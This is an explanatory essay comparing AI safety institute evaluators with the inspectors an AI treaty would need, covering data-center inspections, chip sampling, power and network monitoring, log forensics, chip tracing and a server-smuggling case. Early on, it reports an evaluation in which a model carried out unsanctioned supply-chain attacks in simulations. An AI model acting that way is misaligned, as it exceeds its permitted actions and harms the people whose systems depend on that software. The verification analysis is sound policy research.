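# How AI evaluation staff differ from the inspectors an AI treaty would need

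## What AI safety institutes do and what treaty inspectors would do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes' names vary and keep changing (the British one is now the AI Security Institute), but they do much the same work, and machine-learning researchers do most of it.

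Governments have also begun to discuss limits on AI that would bind states toward one another. A treaty with such limits would need verification, the arms-control term for gathering and judging evidence on whether states are keeping an agreement. The people who do this work, in the field and at headquarters, make up an inspectorate. No AI treaty has an inspectorate, and the institutes are an obvious place to look for the first staff of one because they already hold much of what governments know about advanced AI. How much of the job those people could do depends on how similar testing models is to checking states' compliance.

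### Testing a model

The British institute, AISI, is a fair example of this work. Since November 2023 it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. In an early report on its activities, it reported results on four large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) and several tests of models before their release. In September 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

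Institutes compare methods through a network they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The new name came out of a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In keeping with the new name, when the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they discussed evaluation tools and the difficulty of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions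 in AI measurement* (2026).

The network's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes what an evaluation involves. Evaluators begin with a purpose, such as judging whether a model would help someone break into computer networks. They define exactly what they want to measure, then look for tests that measure it. A test is of little use for comparing the leading models if they all score near the top, and a model's score may be too high if the questions were in its training data. The evaluators then set a protocol, which covers which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how many trials to run and how to score the answers. If another language model scores the answers, as is often the case, the evaluators should compare a sample of its scores with human judgments.

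Evaluation results depend a good deal on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability by adjusting prompts and settings. Evaluators who do this badly may report that a model cannot do something that a more patient user could get it to do.

The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards to find holes, measure how likely it is to behave in particular ways, and run trials to see whether people do better at a task with the model's help than with, say, an internet search. All these methods require the model or at least a way to query it. Evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

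### Checking a state

Suppose a treaty bans its members from training any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (an illustrative figure). A company in one member state releases a powerful new model, and the other members want to know whether its training exceeded the cap.

An evaluator could learn a lot about a model without learning much about whether its training stayed under a treaty's cap on computation. Test scores tend to rise with the amount of computation used in training, but they also rise with better algorithms and better data, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. An unexpectedly high score might justify an investigation, but it could not establish that the developer had exceeded the cap. The model that breaks the treaty may also be one that its owner never releases, so that no outside evaluator ever sees it.

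An inspector would start from the machinery. Large models run on AI chips, specialized processors that data centers hold by the thousand. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second and that achieves 40 percent of this in practice. There are about 2.6 million seconds in thirty days, so in a month the chip gets through

10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes roughly 100,000 such chips for a month, or 10,000 of them for ten months.

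This arithmetic gives the inspector a list of things to find out. One is the number and type of chips at each declared site, meaning each facility that the state has reported under the treaty. Another is the chips' workload, the computation they were actually performing, over the whole period. If a site holds 10,000 chips, and trustworthy records show that they spent most of the year answering users' questions, then nobody completed a forbidden run there. (The site could still have contributed to a larger run spread over several places, so inspectors would have to put the records of different sites together.)

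This work achieves little if the state has left a building off its declaration. An undeclared hall with 50,000 chips could finish the run in two months while the inspectors counted chips elsewhere. So the inspectorate also needs a way to detect undeclared buildings, perhaps from satellite images, electricity use or chip sales that do not match the declaration.

Evaluators and inspectors also deal with different parties. A developer whose model is being tested has usually agreed to the test. A state in breach of a treaty has strong reason to hide it, and even a compliant state will have military and commercial secrets to keep from inspectors. Much of the inspectors' evidence would be records that the inspected party wrote on its own equipment, and evaluators are not trained to work under these conditions.

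The two jobs overlap somewhat. If a treaty limited models' capabilities or required tests before release, its inspectorate would need evaluators. Someone would still have to establish that the model tested was the one the state was using.

The staff an inspectorate needs therefore depend largely on what the treaty asks them to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how negotiators might turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. For example, inspectors could check the claim that "no training run at these sites exceeded 10^26 operations this year", whereas they could not report on a goal such as "train models responsibly". The claim also implies most of the jobs in an inspectorate.

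### Three organizations that verify treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors check that no nuclear material is being diverted to weapons. The agency calls these checks safeguards. It has a standing inspectorate, meaning that its inspectors are permanent employees.

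The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, exists to verify compliance with a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The organization runs a worldwide network of sensors, but it cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected test site because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it have not done so. The organization still trains outside experts to carry out inspections and keeps them on a roster while they work their regular jobs. For now, it calls them surrogate inspectors.

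The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared stockpiles until the work was finished in 2023, and they still visit commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons.

### Civilian programs and arms limits

Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the nuclear field contains two practices with different purposes. People who write about AI verification borrow heavily from that field and often treat it as a single model.

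The IAEA inspects a state's civilian nuclear industry and tries to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted a "significant quantity" of material, which the agency sets at eight kilograms for plutonium. Panda and McKeon describe this as verification within a state.

In arms control, two or more governments agree on a limit, and each wants to verify that the others are observing it. The methods range from stationing inspectors on site to using sensors that detect nuclear tests from a distance. The INF Treaty of 1987, for example, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Under it, American inspectors kept permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

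A cap on training runs would fall partly under both headings. Its purpose would be arms control, at least between the United States and China, since each would accept the limit only if the other did. But inspectors would work among private companies' equipment in commercial data centers, which looks more like the IAEA's work. The choice of approach would affect who the inspectors work for. An agency like the IAEA hires international civil servants who answer to the organization, whereas under the INF Treaty each government sent its own people to the other's territory and combined their reports with its own intelligence. The OPCW probably comes closest to combining the two approaches, since it has dealt with both government arsenals and private industry.

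Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology limited it too. One example is the test-ban talks of early 1963, which Daley (2026) describes at the start of *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests. For AI, technology is also a serious obstacle. Shih and colleagues find that the possible verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will take more research and testing.

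### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

So far governments have produced declarations, a dialogue between Washington and Beijing, and voluntary promises from companies. None of these sets up an inspectorate.

The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have so far agreed only to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts there saw value in the new working groups.

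Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is hard to see how an inspector would check that promise, because it concerns how officers make decisions and leaves little to count. Trump also told the wider meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20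 summit in Miami.

A larger group signed the Paris Declaration on November 9. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the signatories: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories list verification among the areas where they want quick results, but their commitments are mostly about evaluation and reporting. They promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publication of findings that are not sensitive, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. They also say the institutes' network could help make results comparable. Developers agree to support independent evaluation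 "where appropriate" and to keep a means of shutting their models down. Oversight stays with national authorities, so no signatory gains a right to inspect another.

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The declaration mostly calls for more of the work that AI safety institutes already do, so it would mostly need the same kinds of staff. A cap on training runs would instead require inspectors who can enter a data center and establish what its chips have been used for.

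## Inspecting data centers, chips and logs

Most proposals for an AI treaty assume that inspectors will visit data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include on-site inspectors. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) Nobody has yet carried out such an inspection, so any account of one has to combine published proposals with what nuclear inspectors, data-center operators and forensic examiners already do.

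A declared site might have 10,000 chips, eight to a server. Its owner might report that the chips spent the past year on inference (running finished models to answer users) and that no large training run took place there. Inspectors would have to find out whether the chips are the ones on the declared list and whether the owner's report is true.

### Preparing from the declaration

The work starts at headquarters with the state's declaration. This might contain a hardware inventory report, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes as an equivalent of the itemized list of material that nuclear facilities give the IAEA. The report would list a data center's chips, the ordinary processors that manage them, server boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea as hard to introduce soon because some central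 body would need the power to demand such reports, though a treaty could create that power.

A data-center engineer checks the list for consistency. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips correspond to a power supply of about 10 megawatts. If the site has transformers and cooling for 25 megawatts, the engineer will want to know what the rest is for. The extra capacity may be innocent, since operators often build for expansion. A machine-learning engineer can help by judging whether the reported number of users would keep 10,000 chips busy.

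An out-of-date hardware declaration undermines the inspectors' preparation. Operators replace hardware constantly, so a team working from last quarter's declaration will find dozens of discrepancies caused only by routine replacements. The state should therefore update its declaration just before the visit, and the inspectors should keep both versions.

### Entering and mapping the site

The treaty's access rules determine which rooms the inspectors may enter and how soon. Once inside, they ask the host not to move hardware or delete records until the count is finished. A digital forensics examiner compares the site's clocks with a reference clock, because if the clocks disagree by ten minutes, nobody can properly match a log against a power record later.

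Both sides also have to accept the inspection equipment. The host fears that an inspector's camera or laptop will leak trade secrets, and the inspectors cannot rely on equipment the host supplies. Hardware-security engineers from each side examine the other's devices, but they cannot be certain the devices are secure. Cankaya's 2026 draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, cites a review of nuclear verification that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. The draft proposes sharing only very simple parts, such as optical splitters, and making them easy to replace, so that either side can remove one at any time and examine it in a laboratory.

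The data-center engineer then walks through the building with the floor plan, following power feeds and cooling pipes, because a room full of AI chips needs both. A network engineer traces the cables and notes every link that leaves the building. This work is slow and takes no knowledge of machine learning, but everything afterward depends on it. Inspectors can't count chips in a hall they haven't found or monitor traffic on a cable they don't know about. Honest mistakes in the drawings are also likely, since they are not always updated after renovations.

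### Counting chips and choosing a sample

Inspectors can count 1,250 servers by eye, but they cannot see from outside what each one contains. A server's software will list its chips, but that software belongs to the host, so someone has to open servers and look. If a declared chip is missing or has been replaced with a cheaper one, the original may be running at an undeclared site.

Opening every server would disrupt the site for weeks, so the inspectors draw a random sample. Suppose that someone has swapped a share *p* of the chips and that the inspectors examine *n* of them. The chance of finding at least one swapped chip is

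1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of the chips are swapped and the inspectors examine 300, this gives

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 0.95.

The formula treats each draw as independent of the others. In practice nobody examines the same chip twice, so the exact figure comes from counting the possible samples:

1 − C(9,900, 300) / C(10,000, 300) ≈ 0.953,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Either way, the inspectors would miss every swapped chip about once in twenty inspections.

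The calculation assumes that the inspectors' list includes every chip on the site and that each chip is equally likely to be selected. The inspectors must therefore generate the random numbers themselves, after the host has stopped moving hardware. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every swapped chip they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding one falls from 95 to 78 percent. If they wrongly flag one genuine chip in a thousand, about a quarter of sites with no swapped chips will produce a false alarm.

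Drawing about 300 chips individually is more reliable than picking 38 servers at random and examining all eight chips in each, because swapped chips may well sit together. If all 100 swapped chips are in 13 servers, a sample of 38 servers has only a 33 percent chance of including any. But to examine chips drawn individually, the team must open about 270 servers. At half an hour for each (a guess), one team would need more than three working weeks. An inspectorate would want a statistician to help plan this.

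The number of chips inspectors should sample depends on how many missing chips would matter. At the speeds assumed in the earlier example of a 10^26-operation cap, 100 chips would take about 80 years to complete a forbidden run. But if a hundred sites each lost 100 chips, the missing 10,000 could complete one in ten months. The treaty would need something like the IAEA's significant quantity to set the smallest loss that inspectors must be able to detect. For a 95 percent chance of detecting a swap of 10 percent of the chips, inspectors need to examine only 29, compared with about 2,600 for a swap of 0.1 percent.

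### Examining the chosen chips

Hardware forensics means examining equipment to establish what it is, where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. A hardware-security engineer first compares the serial number with the declaration and the manufacturer's records. A printed number is weak evidence because the label may not belong to the chip under it, so the engineer also examines the chip itself. Some AI chips can prove their identity by using a built-in secret key to answer a challenge. The engineer can also compare the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) with the manufacturer's version, and run a short test to see whether the chip has the memory and speed of the declared model.

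The team then physically inspects the hardware for fresh solder, missing parts or parts that do not belong. It might send a few chips to a laboratory, where specialists can compare X-ray or microscope images with those of a chip known to be genuine.

These checks are good at showing that a chip is the wrong model or is not the one on the list, but much worse at showing that nobody has altered a chip that looks genuine. Proof of identity depends on how well the chip protects its key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting this key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open research problem. Repairs will also leave signs of interference on many chips,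 so engineers need the site's repair records when they examine them. The people who are good at this work come from chip design, failure analysis and security testing, and few of them have reason to know how to train a model.

### Seals and cameras

An inspection shows what was in the building on the days of the visit, and seals and cameras extend that finding to the months in between. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analyzed a database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to one another. For AI, they recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop. Scher and Thiergart give cameras a limited role, mainly to show that declared chips do not leave the building.

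Seals work best on things that nobody needs to open, and data-center staff often open servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips has nearly five failures a day. Not all of them require opening a server, but if every server were sealed, staff would still regularly break seals for innocent reasons.

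It would probably make more sense to seal cable routes and unused rooms, point cameras at the exits and loading docks, and have the host log each repair. A hardware-security engineer would choose the seals and where to put them, and technicians would have to maintain the cameras. Inspectors will sometimes be unable to tell what a group of chips is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a simple fallback for these cases, in which the host switches the chips off and the inspectors monitor them to make sure they stay off.

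### Reading power and network equipment

The data-center engineer next checks electricity use. The inspectors can start with the host's meters, but they would prefer to attach their own to the incoming cables. A reading far above what the declared chips could draw suggests undeclared equipment. A normal reading is harder to interpret because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on its settings and the type of numbers it is processing.

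Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this uncertainty matters. They divide the energy that a meter records into parts:

total energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead.

The inspector measures only total energy use, so any uncertainty about how much of it the declared work used could conceal other work. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, the researchers calculated that in the worst case an inspector using a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Under much tighter conditions, which included re-running the declared work at settings the verifier had observed, the figure fell to 5.9 percent at best.

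At a site with 10,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations per second, 5.9 percent of a year's capacity is about 2 × 10^25 operations, well under a cap of 10^26. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage is about twice the cap. Total energy is therefore useful as a cross-check on other evidence but is not enough on its own.

Moment-to-moment changes in power use reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm using a single meter for the whole facility, which needs to take only two readings a second. The software caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But if it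 judged each five-minute stretch separately, that rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Combining a full day's readings cut false alarms to 0.1 percent of runs and still caught at least 87 percent of the hardest-to-detect runs. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the software, so the data-center engineer has to know what else is on the supply.

The network engineer looks at how the chips are connected. Large-scale training requires fast links among many chips, while running a model for users requires them only within a small group. Scher and Thiergart see promise in a rule based on this difference. Their example would let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other, but limit the group's connection to everything else to a bandwidth that is enough for text and too low for efficient training. An inspector could check much of this from the cables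 and switches, without access to anyone's code.

Inspectors can also leave behind network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centers, either on links to the outside world or on internal ones.

No host would let a foreign agency read its customers' traffic, so in the version that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed, the inspectors receive only hashes of it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The tap computes the hashes and sends them to the inspectors over a fiber that the host can also watch, while the host keeps the traffic. Months later, the inspectors can pick a hash at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a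 secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to them. The scheme fails if any link has no tap, which is another reason to map the cables carefully.

### Copying the logs

A data center's job scheduler records which job ran on which chips and when. Chips report their temperature, power use and activity, and switches record traffic. The data center also keeps door records and repair tickets. The digital forensics examiner has to copy all of these so that neither side can dispute the copies later. The examiner must note the state of each system, copy the records without changing the originals and compute a hash of every copy in front of the host. Each side writes down the hashes. If anyone later alters a copy, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

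The examiner then checks whether the records are complete and consistent. Missing days, entries out of order or a clock that jumps backward all need an explanation. Comparing logs from unrelated systems is more revealing. If the scheduler shows a job that occupied 2,000 chips for a week, the power record should show the load and the switches should show the traffic. At the failure rate from Meta's training run, there should also be about seven hardware failures, some of them with repair tickets. According to Krawec, the IAEA similarly compares what states report with what its inspectors collect and with outside sources.

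The most common problem will probably be deleted logs. Companies delete detailed records after weeks or months to save space, so an examiner who arrives in December may find nothing from March unless the treaty requires the host to keep its logs. Logs also contain customers' data, so the host may insist that the examiner work on the premises. Because the host's own machines produce the logs, the examiner must check even a perfectly consistent set against evidence that the host did not produce.

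### Comparing the declared work with the evidence

Inspectors hardly need machine learning expertise for the earlier steps, but they need it to decide whether the chips did the declared work.

Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. The site keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the site then has to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. The example site has about 88 million chip-hours in a year (10,000 chips × 8,760 hours). At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million. Inspectors can rule out a complete run at that site by confirming that the chips spent 19 million chip-hours, a little over a fifth of the total, on inference. If the state has ten such sites and could divide a run among them, the unconfirmed share has to stay below about 8 percent across all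 ten. A real inspectorate would want a wide margin, because a more efficient run would need fewer chip-hours.

A machine-learning engineer can confirm an entry in the register by repeating part of the work. For inference, the engineer gives the same model the same prompts and compares the answers. For training, the engineer starts from a saved copy of the partly trained model, runs the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The formula for sampling chips also applies to records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however many records there are.

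Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires all the software in the system to behave identically, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that inference is normally repeatable if the conditions stay fixed. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is much harder to repeat. Cankaya would begin with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. In the meantime, an engineer who knows these systems well has to judge whether a small mismatch comes from rounding or from a different model.

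Power readings offer another way to check a chip's declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the pattern of the declared work, inference and idling, and flagged anything that did not resemble it, including at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

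How well the monitor works depends on the recordings its software learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor sounded the alarm almost the whole time the chip idled. Kimpson also tested what happens if an operator deliberately runs training during the recordings, and found that the monitor could then miss later training. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the recordings are made. They should also spread the recordings over several days, because a pattern learned from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. From time to time, they would need to run known training to check that the alarm goes off.

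The most useful background for this part of an inspection is experience running large training jobs or serving models to many users. Someone with that experience can tell whether a declared job plausibly needed 2,000 chips for a week. Testing what a finished model can do is a rather different skill.

### Leaving with evidence both sides accept

Before the team leaves, its leader and the host review the findings item by item. The forensics examiner keeps the chain of custody, which records who has held each piece of evidence and the hashes or seal numbers that show nobody has changed it. Each side could keep a copy of the data, and a third copy could be kept under both sides' seals in case they later disagree. If the inspectors counted 9,996 of 10,000 chips and the host says the other four are away for repair, the report includes the count, the host's explanation and the repair tickets.

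An unexplained result does not prove a violation. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have a legitimate cause. The alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work, which could be training or some other undeclared computing job. Cankaya's draft calls for the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or bad faith. One reader replied that frequent false alarms would teach inspectors to ignore real ones, and nobody in the discussion had a good answer. Inspectors can also leave with a suspicion they cannot prove to anyone else if the only proof of a violation is data that the host may lawfully keep secret.

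### What works in late 2026

The least technical methods are the closest to ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of a report by its researchers Scher and Thiergart, says that visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras if governments gave them access. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that most of the other methods in their report needed years of research and development.

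| Method | What it checks | State in late 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Which chips are on site and whether they stay there | Usable now, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures | Whether anyone has opened a server | Still need suitable designs | Baker and colleagues |
| Current probe on a chip | Whether the work resembles the declaration | Laboratory prototype, one chip | Kimpson |
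| Power meter for a whole site | Whether the load has the rhythm of training | Meters exist; the analysis has run only on simulated data | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Hashing network taps | Whether declared work explains the site's traffic | Detailed design; parts in pilots | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work gives the recorded results | Pilot on one rack | Amodo |
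| Reports from the chip itself | Which code and model the chip ran | Needs research and development | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Baker and colleagues say that methods built into the chip could eventually reveal the most, but that they also pose severe security problems and states might have to replace insecure chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that the protected mode in which AI chips can produce evidence of the work they have done did not yet cover jobs that use several chips at once, such as frontier training runs, which use thousands. NVIDIA had suggested adding support for such jobs.

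Sensors have made quick progress, though mostly on single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report and tested them on 152 workloads. This method needs no new equipment, so it would be cheap to introduce, but the readings pass through machines that the host controls. Kimpson's probe avoids that weakness, but Kimpson tested it on a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how the recordings would scale to a site that serves many models under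 changing demand.

Re-running the host's work to check it is difficult for institutional as well as technical reasons. The host will not send its models to the inspectors' computers, and the inspectors will not accept a check run on the host's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore call for small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart use the phrase "a tall order" for computing infrastructure that rival states both trust.

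Baker and colleagues also describe methods that depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need comparatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker's team expects states to be able to get around the on-chip methods, taps and sensors until there is substantial further progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that rules on data-center computation are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified.

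A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to begin with visits, cameras and logs. Its first inspectors would mostly be data-center engineers, hardware specialists and forensic examiners, with a smaller group of machine-learning engineers to judge the declared work and prepare for the newer methods.

Work on those methods has at least moved beyond design. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with re-run computation on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers chooses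 the tests and publishes the results, including the failures.

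## Tracing chips and finding undeclared sites

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared site by counting and metering chips at declared ones. An inspectorate could trace chips from the factory and look for any that never reached a declared site, or it could look for the undeclared building itself. Most of this work is done at a desk, and most people who know how to do it work for customs services, accounting firms and intelligence agencies.

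### Following a chip from the factory

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, makes a batch of chips on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging plant joins each chip to stacks of fast memory. A server maker installs the chips, often eight to a server, and sells the servers to the company that will run them, directly or through a reseller. All these businesses keep records for their own purposes.

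| Stage | Records | What a discrepancy could mean | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Wafers made, chips that passed testing | The factory made more working chips than it reported | Chip-production engineer |
| Packaging plant | Deliveries of chips and memory, serial numbers issued | Some finished chips have no serial number on file | Chip-production engineer, auditor |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which server, orders, warranty claims | The customer is too small for its order | Forensic accountant |
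| Reseller | Invoices, bank payments, the buyer's statement of who will use the goods | The buyer is a front for someone else | Forensic accountant, trade lawyer |
| Carrier and customs | Contents, weight, value and route of each shipment | The goods traveled on to another country | Customs analyst |
| Data center | Equipment list, power contract, repair orders | The servers never arrived | Data-center engineer, investigator |

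A forensic accountant uses invoices, contracts and bank statements to reconstruct what a company did, and would notice if a firm with no customers had bought $50 million of servers. A customs analyst knows what normal shipments look like and would question a crate declared as cooling fans that weighs as much as a rack of servers. A trade lawyer works out which documents the law required for a shipment, so the others can tell when one is missing.

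An inspectorate could also add the records up:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in stock or in transit − chips scrapped.

The IAEA does a similar calculation for plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. Its analysts compare a state's accounts with the agency's own measurements and test statistically whether the two agree, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

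For chips, the sum has to be very accurate. If the world's factories made 5 million AI chips a year (an illustrative figure), an error of 1 percent would be 50,000 chips, enough to fill the undeclared hall in the earlier example. Factory records alone are unlikely to be that accurate. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each, and 85 percent of the chips work, giving 51,000. If the factory claims that only 80 percent work, it reports 48,000 and can sell the other 3,000 in secret. A production engineer might find 80 percent believable. But if each chip needs six stacks of memory, somebody had to buy 18,000 extra stacks, and the memory maker's sales records may show them. Tracing works best when inspectors compare records from companies that have no reason to lie for one another.

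### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors have described in detail how smugglers get around such records. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to China. In its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, calls this the largest chip-smuggling case ever.

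The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. In 2024 and 2025, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, with false documents naming it as their final user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million of servers took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, which is a guess, that is about 10,000 chips, enough to break the example cap within a year.

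The buyer also had to pass inspections. When Super Micro's own compliance staff checked the warehouse in August 2025, the smugglers had filled it with non-working replica servers. The staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, before a visit from the Commerce Department, a surveillance camera filmed a broker named Willy Sun and an associate loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto replicas and boxes. Sun lied to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment.

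Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant remains at large, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

Checking serial numbers against a list could not have exposed this scheme, because the numbers were genuine. A hardware engineer who opened a few boxes and switched on the servers would probably have exposed it within an hour. An accountant might have become suspicious without visiting the site. A company that has spent $2.5 billion on servers should have a data center, a large power contract and paying customers, and it loses money every day the servers sit in a warehouse.

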